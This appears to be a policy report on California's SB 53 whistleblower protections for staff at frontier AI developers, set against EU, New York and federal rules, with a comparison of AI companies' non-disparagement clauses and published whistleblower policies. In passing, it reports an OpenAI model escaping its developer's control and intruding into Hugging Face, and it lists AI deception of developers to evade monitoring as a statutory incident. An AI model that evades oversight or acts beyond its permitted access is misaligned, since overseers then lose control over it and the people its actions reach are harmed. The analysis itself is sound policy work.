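A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, an AI model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total, so a company can pass the threshold by training an older model further. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. No frontier developer may stop covered staff from making protected reports or punish them for doing so, and each must tell them their rights. Only large frontier developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel.

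Outsiders cannot easily tell which developers have crossed the computing threshold. In January 2026, the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* counted OpenAI and xAI as the only publicly known frontier developers, and OpenAI as the only large one. A December 2025 investigation by the San Francisco Public Press treated Anthropic as one of the large firms subject to the law. The threshold is fixed while training runs grow, and Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) expected many more models to pass it in the coming years. A company that was below the threshold in January should check again before assuming it still is.

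A covered employee is one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The Labor Code lists four kinds of incident:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, or alters or steals them, and this causes death, injury or property loss;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
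- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

SB 53's definition of a covered employee could include a large part of a company or only a few dozen people. The Institute for Law & AI points out that anyone working on information security is in some sense responsible for preventing the theft of weights, so a broad reading would include them. A narrow reading might include only the safety team, or only its members who deal with catastrophic risks. The legislature told courts to construe the act liberally, which favours the broad reading, but an employee deciding whether to speak cannot be sure a court will agree. A company can remove the doubt by telling all its staff in writing that it regards them as covered. AIWI thinks OpenAI may already take this view, because OpenAI's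 policy lets any employee use the anonymous channel for these concerns.

SB 53's definition of a covered employee excludes contractors, although AI companies use them for work such as testing models for dangerous behaviour. The Institute for Law & AI thinks someone who works full-time for one company on a long contract might persuade a court that they count as an employee. The rules also apply only to people whose employment falls under California law, so they don't cover Google DeepMind's staff in London.

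### What covered staff may report

A covered employee may report that the company has broken the transparency chapter, or that its activities "pose a specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" because of a catastrophic risk. A report of danger does not have to involve a breach of law. This partly addresses the Right to Warn letter's complaint that whistleblower law did not cover risks that were not yet regulated.

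The definition of catastrophic risk is narrow, however. It means a foreseeable and material risk that the company's work will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. In that incident a model must also do one of these things:

- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
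- carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The definition leaves out some large dangers. If a criminal gang directs a model to attack hospital computers, a human is in charge, so the attack probably does not count, no matter how many patients die. Harm that builds up through many small incidents does not count either. The law also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, so many objections like Sofia Liguori's to Google's military contracts would not qualify.

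Under the text of SB 53, covered employees are protected when they report catastrophic risks or breaches of the transparency chapter, whether or not anyone has been hurt. The Public Press reported that, outside the catastrophic scenario, the law protects staff only after an AI system has caused injury or death, but this confuses two definitions. The list of critical safety incidents, most of which involve actual harm, determines who is a covered employee. Those employees may report a danger before it causes harm. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, told the newspaper that he thought protection would apply "before or after" harm.

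A whistleblower needs only reasonable cause to believe in the danger, not proof of it. Tracy Rosenberg of the advocacy group Oakland Privacy therefore overstated the test when she objected that a whistleblower would need "a crystal ball" to show how much damage a risk would do. But her worry is sound for a cautious employee, who may not know whether a flaw could kill 5 people or 500, and who loses the protection if a court finds only the smaller number plausible.

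OpenAI's escaped model shows how the threshold works. SB 53's list includes both a cyberattack without human oversight and an escape from the developer's control. But an employee who foresaw the intrusion into Hugging Face would also have needed reasonable cause to expect more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that SB 53 did not cover the incident.

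### Contracts and non-disparagement clauses

A company's first step is to read its own agreements. Section 1107.1 forbids a frontier developer from making, adopting, enforcing or entering into any rule, policy or contract that prevents a covered employee from making a protected disclosure. Employees may make these disclosures to the attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over them, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. Because the ban covers enforcement, a company that had staff sign a broad promise of silence in 2022 breaks the law if it now uses that promise to stop a covered employee from going to the attorney general.

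Developers also may not enter into a contract that stops a covered employee from making a disclosure protected by section 1102.5, the state's general whistleblower rule. Section 1102.5 itself refers to employers' rules and policies. SB 53 extends the protection to contracts, but only for covered employees.

SB 53 bans using any clause to block the reports it protects, but it does not ban non-disparagement clauses themselves. A company can comply by adding an exception for protected reports. It can still forbid covered employees to criticise it in a newspaper, on a podcast or on social media, even if the criticism is about safety or based on public facts. The clause that OpenAI used until 2024 would break the law only to the extent that it kept a covered employee from reporting to one of the listed recipients.

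It is less clear whether a vague clause "prevents" a disclosure if it merely frightens someone out of making one. The SEC's rule forbids any action to "impede" a report, which is a broader word. A careful company should not rely on the difference, and can put an exception like this in every agreement:

> Nothing you have signed with us stops you from giving information to the California attorney general, a federal authority or any other government agency, or to anyone here who can investigate or correct a problem. You do not need our permission and you do not have to tell us. This remains true after you leave. We will not reduce your pay, cancel your equity or stop you selling it because you gave such information.

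The sentence about leaving goes further than the statute, which does not mention former staff. The statute defines a covered employee, in the present tense, as "an employee" with certain responsibilities. The ban on entering into silencing contracts should therefore apply to a separation agreement signed before someone's last day, but the company can argue that it does not apply to one signed a week after they leave. A former employee whom the company shuts out of a share sale for writing to the attorney general would have to persuade a court to read "employee" broadly. The instruction to construe the act liberally would help.

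The act does not mention equity as a form of pay. Cancelling a covered employee's vested units because of a protected report would be an obvious case of retaliation, but the statute does not define retaliation or give examples. Under section 1107.2, loss of value of equity does not count as property damage, so a crash in the company's shares cannot by itself make a risk catastrophic. The Public Press misread this provision as a limit on what a whistleblower could sue to recover.

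### Notice, the anonymous channel and updates

A frontier developer must give covered employees clear notice of their rights in one of two ways. It can keep a notice on display in every workplace, give new covered employees an equivalent one, and send it periodically to those who work remotely. Or it can send each covered employee a written notice at least once a year and make sure they acknowledge it. The annual notice leaves better evidence of compliance, and if it goes to everyone, the company does not have to decide who is covered. The law does not require a company to tell individuals whether they are covered, so an engineer who receives no notice may wrongly conclude that they have no rights.

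A large frontier developer must also provide "a reasonable internal process" through which covered employees can report anonymously. The company must send the person who reported a monthly update on the status of the investigation and what it has done in response. The law sets no deadline for a decision, so a company could keep sending updates saying it is still investigating.

At least once a quarter, the company must share the disclosures and its responses with its officers and directors. If a report alleges wrongdoing by one of them, this requirement does not apply to that person. The law refers to the disclosures themselves rather than a summary, so details that identify the whistleblower could reach senior managers. The company should ask the whistleblower, through the anonymous channel, which details to remove.

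The Institute for Law & AI finds several weaknesses in this part of the act. The statute does not define "reasonable", so a company might let its own lawyers run the channel, or an executive who could be the subject of a report. It also does not forbid companies from trying to identify anonymous reporters. And an employee needs only good faith to use the channel, but needs reasonable cause to believe in the danger or breach to have a claim for retaliation, so someone who reports an honest but poorly founded worry may have no protection if a manager works out who they are. Companies can close this gap by promising in their policies to protect everyone who reports in good faith, as OpenAI does.

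### What AIWI found in OpenAI's policy

AIWI judged that OpenAI's 2026 policy met SB 53's main structural requirements, with an anonymous reporting channel, a ban on retaliation and a right to report outside the company. But it found no explicit commitment to four things it thought the law required, some of which are more serious than others.

| Missing commitment, according to AIWI | What the statute requires | How serious the omission is |
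|---|---|---|
| Monthly updates to the person reporting | An update every month on the investigation and the response | A clear gap: the policy commits to an update within 30 days and then sets no date until the case closes |
| Quarterly reports to officers and directors | Sharing disclosures and responses at least once a quarter | A gap in the text, though the company could do this without telling staff |
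| Annual notice of rights, displayed at all times | Either a permanent display or an annual written notice | Slight: the notice can be a separate document |
| Separate escalation when senior leaders are involved | Leaving the accused officer or director out of the quarterly sharing | The law asks for less than AIWI suggests, and OpenAI checks for conflicts of interest when it assigns a case |

Staff who read only the policy would expect less than the law gives them, although an omission from the policy does not prove a breach of the law. A covered employee who anonymously reports a catastrophic danger is legally entitled to monthly updates, even if OpenAI handles the report through its informal safety review.

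This changes the example of the engineer who reported an unfinished Preparedness Framework test on 1 June. A large developer that fails to follow its own published framework violates SB 53. If the Preparedness Framework is part of the framework that OpenAI publishes under the law, and the engineer is a covered employee, an update was due by about 1 July in either column of that table. OpenAI could comply by adding one sentence that commits it to monthly updates on every safety report until it closes the case.

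### What an employee can win in court

Suppose a covered employee reports a danger in March and the company dismisses them in May. They can sue, and under section 1107.1 they must first show by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning more likely than not, that their report was a contributing factor in the dismissal. It need not have been the only or main reason. The company must then show by clear and convincing evidence, a considerably higher standard, that it would have dismissed them anyway for legitimate and independent reasons. A company with no written record of poor performance from before the report will find this difficult.

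The employee can also ask a court for a temporary order while the case continues, for example to undo the dismissal. The court must grant suitable relief if there is reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the law, and it must consider whether the company's conduct would deter other covered employees from speaking up. An appeal does not suspend the order. The company can still discipline the employee for conduct unrelated to the claim.

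Lawyers disagree about whether a whistleblower can recover damages. Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025) describes the relief as limited to injunctions and attorneys' fees, while the Institute for Law & AI believes that damages could also be available. Section 1107.1 names only injunctions and fees, but its remedies add to those available under other state laws. An employee dismissed for reporting a breach of law could therefore probably claim damages under the older laws. An employee who reported a danger that broke no law has a weaker argument, because section 1102.5 does not protect such reports.

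Under SB 53, a large developer faces a penalty of up to $1 million each time it fails to publish a required document, report an incident or follow its own framework, and only the attorney general can sue for it. These penalties do not cover retaliation, for which the maximum state penalty remains $10,000 under section 1102.5. The Institute for Law & AI considers that far too small to deter a company with more than $500 million in revenue. A dismissed employee's own lawsuit is the bigger threat, but only if the employee is willing to sue.

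### A safety researcher and an engineer

Suppose two people at a large developer see the same unpublished test results. One is a researcher who tests whether models can help with biological weapons and is clearly a covered employee. The other is an engineer who maintains the billing system and, on any ordinary reading, is not. The table shows whether SB 53 or section 1102.5 would protect each of them from retaliation for reporting a lawful danger or a breach. The lawful danger is a risk of mass deaths that the company has assessed as its framework requires. The breach is a false public statement by the company about how it follows that framework.

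| Who speaks, and to whom | Report of a lawful danger | Report of a breach of SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher to a manager | Protected by SB 53 | Protected by SB 53 |
| Researcher to the attorney general | Protected by SB 53 | Protected by SB 53 |
| Researcher to a journalist | Not protected | Not protected |
| Engineer to a manager | Not protected | Protected by section 1102.5 |
| Engineer to the attorney general | Not protected | Protected by section 1102.5 |
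| Engineer to a journalist | Not protected | Not protected |

Before 2026, a company that misdescribed its safety tests to the public had often broken no law that staff could cite. SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It also prohibits large frontier developers from misstating how they follow their frameworks. Both rules exempt statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. One of the law's larger effects is that any employee with reasonable cause to believe the company has broken either rule can now report it to the authorities.

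The engineer has no such right when reporting the lawful danger, and would have to hope that a court applied California's public-policy exception to at-will employment. Section 1102.5 also does not cover employers' action against staff who reveal trade secrets. Section 1107.1 has no such exception, so the researcher has stronger protection than the engineer when giving an unpublished test result to the attorney general.

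SB 53 protects neither of them for talking to a journalist, even if the danger is imminent and the authorities have ignored it. The Institute for Law & AI doubts that "federal authority" includes members of Congress, although OpenAI's policy lists Congress among the bodies its staff may approach. The Office of Emergency Services receives companies' incident reports, but it is not a listed recipient for reports of a danger that breaks no law, so the researcher should take such a report to the attorney general.

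### How the bill became narrower

Wiener's previous bill, SB 1047, would have protected far more people. *Governor Newsom Vetoes SB 1047, Rejecting AI Whistleblower Protections* (Broad-Cavanagh, 2024) noted that the bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, contained protections against retaliation. According to the Public Press, these covered contractors, advisers and board members, and applied to any risk of serious harm. Most of SB 1047 concerned safety itself. It would have required developers to be able to shut down their models and banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. After the veto, Newsom convened an expert group, which recommended transparency and protection for contractors and third parties as well as employees.

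SB 53 began close to that recommendation. According to a July analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), the bill then protected employees generally and barred developers from using contracts to silence outside firms that assess catastrophic risk. It lost both provisions in early September. A later analysis by the committee (2025) attributes the narrowing to "opposition concerns" and lists the removal of contractors among the changes.

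The public record does not show who asked for the whistleblower amendments. The Public Press found letters in which opponents of the bill objected strongly to the early protections, but the Senate withheld its direct correspondence with Wiener, and he said he could not recall the details. His staff confirmed discussions with TechNet, a technology trade group. Anthropic gave what they called "technical assistance" and publicly supported the bill. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI opposed the bill, then asked the state in August 2026 to strengthen it.

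The fullest public account of the companies' reasoning comes from Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill. He told the Public Press that companies feared for their trade secrets and reputations, and that if too many people qualified for whistleblower protection, more would use it unfairly. He thought the companies had a legitimate interest to weigh against public safety.

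The Signals Network, a non-profit that supports whistleblowers, replied that the broadest possible definition best protects whistleblowers and the public. SB 53 also limits the risk to trade secrets, because it protects reports only to the government and to people inside the company, not to competitors or the press. Reports from covered employees are exempt from the state's public records law, and officials must "strongly consider" trade secrets before passing a report on. Secrecy is a good reason to limit who may receive a report, as the law already does, but a much weaker reason to limit who may make one, particularly since an outside tester often sees the same results as the company's own researcher.

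Gandhi's point about unfair use is stronger. The burden of proof makes it hard to dismiss anyone who has filed a report, so an employee who expects to be dismissed could file one to protect their job. Companies understandably want to limit who the law covers. But the employee still needs reasonable cause to believe that dozens of people are in danger, which is hard to invent, and other industries manage under broader rules. The Public Press found that federal laws for aviation, motor vehicles and railways protect contractors as well as employees, and cover reports of safety hazards that break no law.

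Outside testers lost the most protection. Ganz and Koch observe in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* that non-disclosure agreements can still stop an evaluation firm from warning a regulator, or even the developer's own board, about a danger the developer chooses to ignore. Koch founded AIWI and both work on whistleblowing, so they are advocates as well as analysts, but they describe the law's text correctly. A developer that wants independent evaluation to be meaningful can give testers a contractual right to report to the authorities.

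### Guidance and enforcement so far

Before 2027, the public will learn little about how staff use the law. From 1 January 2027, the attorney general must publish an annual report with anonymised, combined information on the reports it has reviewed from covered employees. The Office of Emergency Services must do the same for critical safety incidents. These summaries will be the main official evidence because individual reports are exempt from the public records law. If the first summary shows few employee reports, that could mean there were few dangers, staff were cautious, or the definition of a covered employee was read narrowly.

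The main route to the attorney general is a hotline that existed before SB 53. The Institute for Law & AI criticises it for lacking a duty of confidentiality, but the Assembly committee's analyses describe a duty on officials to keep the identities of the caller and the employer secret during their initial review. The duty as described does not extend beyond that review, so a caller who needs lasting secrecy may want legal advice before calling.

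The officials who receive a report need to understand it. Ganz and Koch reported that the attorney general's office was hiring an AI expert. The Institute for Law & AI points out that the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when a danger breaks no law. According to the lawyers Gray and Noveroske, the Office of Emergency Services first provided interim contact details for incident reports while it prepared a formal system.

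*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes California as still making basic choices about the law in November 2026, including how to sort incoming information about incidents. In September, Newsom had ordered state agencies to recommend further measures, among them wider incident reporting and mandatory independent checks. The recommendations were due on 16 November, according to *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026). Companies should therefore check the current text of sections 1107 to 1107.2 before each annual notice.

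The federal government could also weaken the law. SB 53 does not apply to the extent that federal law overrides it or that it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the US attorney general to sue states over their AI laws. Moses lists California's AI laws among the targets of the Justice Department's task force.

### Europe, New York and Congress

Article 87 of the EU AI Act applies the existing Whistleblowing Directive to reports of breaches of the Act, from 2 August 2026 under the original timetable. The directive protects many people whom SB 53 leaves out, such as former staff and contractors. The AI Act also makes a breach of EU law easier to show, because it requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms. It presumes that a model is in this group if it was trained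 with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. A researcher in Paris who thinks a serious danger has gone unaddressed can often describe it as a failure of that duty.

The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, opened an online tool for anonymous reports in November 2025. Ganz and Koch suggest that American insiders might use it if they find no equally expert office at home. This would be risky, because SB 53 does not name the AI Office as a recipient, and the directive would give little practical help to someone fired in San Francisco.

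Measure 8.3 of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI concerns a healthy "risk culture". The code is voluntary, but developers can use it to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. The measure's examples of good practice include telling staff each year about the company's whistleblower policy, making the policy easy to find, for instance by publishing it, and not retaliating against people who give the authorities information about systemic risks. SB 53 requires a channel and a notice but not a published policy. The code encourages publication, though signatories can show a healthy culture in other ways.

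New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, has no whistleblower protections of its own, so the state's existing law applies. The Public Press reports that OpenAI and Leading the Future, a political group funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, pressed Hochul to match the bill to SB 53. Hochul proposed replacing the bill's text with wording taken almost entirely from SB 53, but its sponsors resisted and kept some stronger provisions. New York's existing law protects whistleblowers better than SB 53 does. It covers contractors and former employees, and it protects reports of a "substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety" with no minimum number of victims. Under that law, the billing engineer could have reported the danger to a regulator even though it was lawful.

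Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups it with California's and New York's laws as rules on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

The proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would extend similar protection nationwide. As introduced in May 2025, it would cover current and former employees and contractors who report a substantial and specific danger from AI to public safety, public health or national security, whether to a regulator, to Congress or inside the company. Employers could not use a contract to make people give up these rights. The bill would not protect people who told a journalist. AIWI noted in January 2026 that Congress had not enacted it, and later that year Sayidali and colleagues were still urging Congress to pass such protection. Until it does, an AI employee's right to warn the government about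 a danger that breaks no law depends largely on which state they work in.

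## How to tell whether rivals followed

An AI worker's employer largely determines what they may say after they leave and whether they can find out in advance how the company would handle a report. OpenAI changed its exit papers in May 2024 and published its whistleblower policy five months later, before any other leading AI developer did. Several rivals have since announced changes, some of them smaller than they first appear. The easiest way to compare the companies is to list the separate steps a rival might copy and look for evidence of each.

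### Four steps and the evidence for each

A company that wanted to match OpenAI, or go beyond it, could:

1. stop asking departing staff to sign a non-disparagement agreement;
2. release the people who have already signed one;
3. publish its whole whistleblower policy;
4. publish figures on how people use the policy and what happens to them afterwards.

Exit papers are private, so outsiders usually have only the company's description of them, which may cover just its standard documents or a single country. The papers of someone who left recently are better evidence. A letter or email that a former employee is willing to show is good evidence of a release. Anyone can check whether a policy, and any documents it refers readers to, will open without a company login. Figures are most useful if the company publishes them every year, because it could pick a good year for a one-off report.

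A company can take any of these steps without the others. The table shows where eight companies stood in early December 2026. For Meta, xAI and Mistral, it relies mainly on the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades AI companies' safety practices using evidence up to 3 June 2026. No later changes at those three companies are known.

| Company | Stopped using the clause for leavers | Released past signers | Published the whole policy | Published figures |
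|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | May 2024, except mutual clauses | May 2024, except mutual clauses | October 2024, revised January 2026 | No |
| Anthropic | June 2024 | Partly: July 2024 promise not to enforce the clause against safety concerns | Partly: December 2025, revised March 2026 | No |
| Google DeepMind | November 2026, for new hires | No: November 2026 assurance that it will not enforce the clause against leavers | No: public code of conduct only | No |
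| Meta | Not known; still enforcing one agreement in 2026 | No release known | No: public summary only | No |
| xAI | Reported in 2025 that it had no such clause | Not known | No | No |
| Mistral | Not known | Not known | No | No |
| Microsoft | Not known | Not known | Not rated | Yes, yearly |
| Amazon | Not known | Not known | Not rated | Not rated |

IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026) reports that new hires at Google will no longer face restrictions after they leave, but that existing contracts will not change. Everyone who joined DeepMind on the old terms therefore has only the assurance a Google executive gave UK staff the same week.

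Meta has instead enforced a non-disparagement agreement against Sarah Wynn-Williams, its former policy director. The order it obtained bars her from promoting her memoir, and in June 2026 her lawyer said that he could not promote the book either. The Future of Life Institute found the quality of Meta's whistleblower policy reasonable but thought the company had undermined it by enforcing the agreement. The NLRB had found some of Meta's earlier confidentiality and non-disparagement clauses unlawful.

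The gaps for Microsoft and Amazon exist mostly because neither AIWI nor the institute grades them on whistleblowing, although both companies develop AI models. The institute does cite Microsoft, alongside Volkswagen and Siemens, as a large company that publishes yearly whistleblowing statistics. But company-wide figures would mix complaints about expenses and harassment with any about AI, so readers could learn little from them about how Microsoft treats a warning about a model.

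### AIWI's campaign

AIWI launched its Publish Your Policies campaign on 30 July 2025 at a National Whistleblower Day event in Washington. According to AIWI's *New Campaign Calls on AI Companies to Publish Their Whistleblowing Policies* (2025), more than 30 organisations and experts backed it, including Transparency International, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and Lawrence Lessig, the lawyer who had represented Daniel Kokotajlo.

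AIWI rates companies' openness about their whistleblowing policies on three levels. A company at Level 0 discloses little more than that it has a policy, perhaps with a general promise not to retaliate and an address for reports. At Level 1 the whole policy is public. At Level 2 the company also publishes evidence of how well the policy works. AIWI assessed OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Mistral. All six had reached Level 0, only OpenAI had reached Level 1, and none had reached Level 2.

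A weak policy can still reach Level 1, because AIWI rates only whether outsiders can read the policy. AIWI's description of Level 1 includes a clear statement that the policy creates enforceable rights, timelines for investigations and feedback, and a process for appeals, but only as examples. OpenAI's 2024 policy had none of these.

In December 2025 AIWI reported that four of the six companies still had not published their whistleblowing policies, which leaves OpenAI and Anthropic as the two that had. Anthropic's published policy covers only breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), and the company told the Future of Life Institute in 2026 that its broader whistleblowing policy was still internal. If "whole policy" is taken literally, only OpenAI counts. AIWI's campaign table shows Anthropic below Level 1, which fits that stricter reading, though AIWI may not have updated the table.

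One company responded to the campaign with a cease-and-desist letter after AIWI contacted it and asked its employees whether they supported better internal channels. Karl Koch, AIWI's founder, told Transformer that AIWI had offered the company help before and after the launch. He declined to name the company because he was still trying to work with it. The account comes only from AIWI, and because the company is unnamed, the letter is not evidence against any particular company.

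AIWI argues that companies lose nothing by publishing, because a whistleblower policy contains procedures and no trade secrets. Companies outside AI, including the chip-equipment maker ASML, the brewer Heineken and the bank ABN Amro, already publish theirs. AIWI also cites a 2020 George Washington University study of nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 listed US companies, which found that companies with more reports tended to have fewer government fines and lawsuits. The study is decent evidence for having a channel that people use, but weaker evidence for publishing the policy, which it did not test.

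The companies that keep their whistleblower policies private have given weak reasons. In summer 2025 xAI told the Future of Life Institute that its policy applied only to its own employees. Meta replied in 2026 that its policy was available to all its staff and summarised in its public code of conduct. Neither is a reason to stop other people from reading the text. Publishing the policies would also let current staff read them at home without having to ask, and let job applicants compare employers. Neither Meta nor Alphabet, Google's parent, replied when Transformer asked whether they would publish.

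### The Future of Life Institute's indexes

The Future of Life Institute covered whistleblowing in the summer 2025, winter 2025 and summer 2026 editions of its index. In the first, it rated only OpenAI's policy as fully public. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had published fragments, such as a section in a safety framework or a code of conduct. In the winter edition, the institute still found no public policy at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI, although Anthropic expected to share more soon.

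In the Future of Life Institute's late 2025 survey, Google said its whistleblowing policy was public. It linked to its code of conduct and added that it had "several internal policies that cover whistleblowing". The institute still recorded that Google DeepMind had no public policy, and AIWI also rates it at Level 0.

The institute and AIWI are right about this. In its code, Google tells staff and contractors where they can raise concerns and promises not to retaliate. A researcher would need the internal policies to find out who would investigate a report, how long it would take, or what to do if the investigator is a friend of the accused. When the institute asked again in 2026, Google replied that nothing had changed.

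Companies have been quicker to answer the survey than to publish their whistleblowing policies. OpenAI and xAI were the only US companies to answer its whistleblowing questions in summer 2025. Anthropic and Google joined them that winter. In 2026, Meta answered for the first time and xAI did not respond. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told Fortune (2025) that the industry had begun to take the index more seriously, and cited Google's transparency about its whistleblower policy as an example of progress. Google had become more open by answering the questions, but it kept its internal policies private.

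Survey answers can also reveal changes that a company never announces. In summer 2025, xAI said that its investigators needed management's approval to open a case and that staff could not report anonymously. By winter, it said that investigators could act on their own and that staff could report anonymously, though with no specific technical protection for their identity. It had also said in summer that its policy covered four kinds of concern, including safety concerns where no rule was broken, but by winter it listed only violations of the law. Without the policy's text, outsiders cannot tell whether xAI rewrote the policy or just answered the survey differently.

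In 2026 the institute scored each company's policy from 0 to 10 on 29 criteria, which fall into five groups such as investigations and protection from retaliation. The first column of figures shows the average of the five group scores, and the others show the scores on three of the 29 criteria.

| Company | Overall average | Easy for the people it covers to find | States that non-disparagement and confidentiality agreements cannot block safety reports | Measures how well its system works |
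|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 5.7 | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| Google | 5.6 | 2 | 9 | 0 |
| OpenAI | 5.4 | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| Meta | 4.7 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| xAI | 1.0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Mistral | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Google scored higher than OpenAI overall without publishing its policy, because the institute gives credit for survey answers. A company can therefore gain points by answering questions about a policy that outsiders can't read, whereas anyone can check OpenAI's and Anthropic's claims against their published policies. However, AIWI cites an evaluation of more than 70 companies' whistleblower systems in the Netherlands that placed Google among the bottom three.

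Google's 9 for exempting safety reports also needs careful reading, because it did not mean that Google's staff were free to speak. Four months after the index came out, British staff at DeepMind drew public attention to clauses that banned them for life from criticising the company. These clauses do not necessarily contradict the score, which concerns whistleblowing reports, because they mainly restricted public criticism.

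The survey asks whether a company's agreements could deter staff from disclosing safety concerns. It was not designed to find lifelong bans on criticism. One of the four possible answers is that the clauses restrict only public disclosure, not reports inside the company or to regulators. A company could truthfully choose that answer whether its ban on criticism ended with the job or lasted for life.

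Some of the scores look too low. OpenAI received 0 for two-way communication between anonymous reporters and investigators, although AIWI had listed this as a strength of OpenAI's 2024 policy. Small differences in the averages therefore mean little. The zeros for measuring how well the systems work are more reliable, because all nine companies in the index received one and AIWI independently found no company at Level 2.

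### Why companies changed their contracts

Companies might have been copying a leader, responding to a scandal or the fear of one, giving in to a campaign or obeying a law. The changes to contracts are easier to explain than the whistleblower policies because they came so soon after bad publicity.

OpenAI dropped its clause within a week of Vox's first article. Google assured its British staff within days of the Washington Post's report in November 2026. By then, Google had known about OpenAI's change for two and a half years, and a current and a former DeepMind employee had signed the Right to Warn letter in 2024. If OpenAI's example had been enough to persuade Google, it would probably have acted much earlier. SB 53 doesn't explain the change either, since it does not cover staff in London or ban non-disparagement clauses.

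Anthropic changed its standard agreements two weeks after the OpenAI story, before anyone had publicly accused it of wrongdoing. It did not announce the change, so it was probably not seeking credit. The timing suggests that OpenAI's embarrassment led Anthropic to review its own documents. If so, Anthropic did in a sense imitate OpenAI, but by correcting a similar problem rather than by following a good example.

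Bad publicity does not always lead a company to release people from these agreements. Meta's action against Wynn-Williams attracted wide coverage, and Meta went on enforcing its agreement with her. One difference is that current staff at OpenAI and Google had a direct stake. OpenAI's employees learned that their own vested equity was at risk, and DeepMind's found the clause in contracts they had signed. A company that competes for AI researchers has more reason to placate staff who might leave than to placate a former director who has already written a book. This would explain why similar publicity had such different effects, but it is a guess based on only a few cases.

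### Why companies published their policies

The order of events matters more here:

- October 2024: OpenAI publishes its policy.
- July 2025: AIWI launches its campaign.
- September 2025: Governor Newsom signs SB 53.
- December 2025: Anthropic publishes its policy on RSP breaches.
- 1 January 2026: SB 53 takes effect.
- 12 January 2026: OpenAI publishes its longer policy.
- March 2026: Anthropic posts a revised version.

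Scandal best explains OpenAI's first policy. OpenAI had spent the summer answering senators' questions about its contracts and responding to the whistleblowers' complaint to the SEC. Other pressures were weaker, since no rival had published a policy, AIWI's campaign did not exist, and Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 the month before. AIWI groups OpenAI with Volkswagen and Apple, which also published their policies after trouble.

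No company followed OpenAI in publishing its policy for 14 months, which is longer than we would expect if publication had spread by imitation. The policy Anthropic then published also looked little like OpenAI's. It covered one kind of breach in detail, while OpenAI's covered almost everything briefly in three pages.

#### Was Anthropic under pressure?

AIWI described Anthropic as the first AI company to publish its whistleblower policy "without regulatory or scandal-driven pressure". The claim about scandal holds up fairly well. Anthropic had its own controversy over secret non-disparagement agreements, but that was 17 months before it published the policy in December 2025, was much milder than OpenAI's, and concerned contracts rather than how staff report concerns. The controversy may have made Anthropic more careful about seeming secretive, but it seems unlikely to have prompted the policy's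 publication.

AIWI's claim about regulation is weaker. Newsom had signed SB 53 less than three months before AIWI's article, and the law was due to take effect two weeks after it. Anthropic had publicly supported the bill and given its drafters technical help, so it knew that large developers would soon need an anonymous reporting channel. Anthropic had also signed the EU's Code of Practice, which lists publishing a whistleblower policy as an example of a healthy risk culture.

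Some evidence suggests that regulation was not the only reason Anthropic published its whistleblowing policy. SB 53 does not require companies to publish their policies. Anthropic had also committed to a reporting process for breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy before the law existed, and in summer 2025 the Future of Life Institute counted that commitment among the published parts of Anthropic's whistleblowing policy. The code of practice cannot have been enough by itself, because Google and Mistral also signed it, and xAI signed its safety chapter, but none of them has published a policy. Koch told Transformer that Anthropic had acted without direct pressure from regulators. No regulator is known to have asked Anthropic to publish, but the company could see that regulation was coming.

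AIWI's description also omits its own role. Its campaign had been asking Anthropic to publish since July, and the institute's index had marked the company down for publishing only fragments. Anthropic told the institute it would share more soon, and then did. This is the best evidence that campaigning worked. But the same campaign addressed four other companies that had not published, and none has done so in the 16 months since the launch. The campaign probably gave a company that already wanted a reputation for openness a reason to act sooner.

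#### OpenAI's second policy and the effect of the law

OpenAI released its longer policy on the twelfth day that SB 53 was in force. The policy refers to the law and links to the attorney general's page for whistleblowers, so the law shaped some of it. But it omits the monthly updates that the law requires, so compliance with SB 53 probably wasn't its main purpose. AIWI notes that the policy also has provisions for the EU, India, Ireland, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. OpenAI seems to have been overhauling its rules everywhere it employs people, with California's deadline as one reason to finish.

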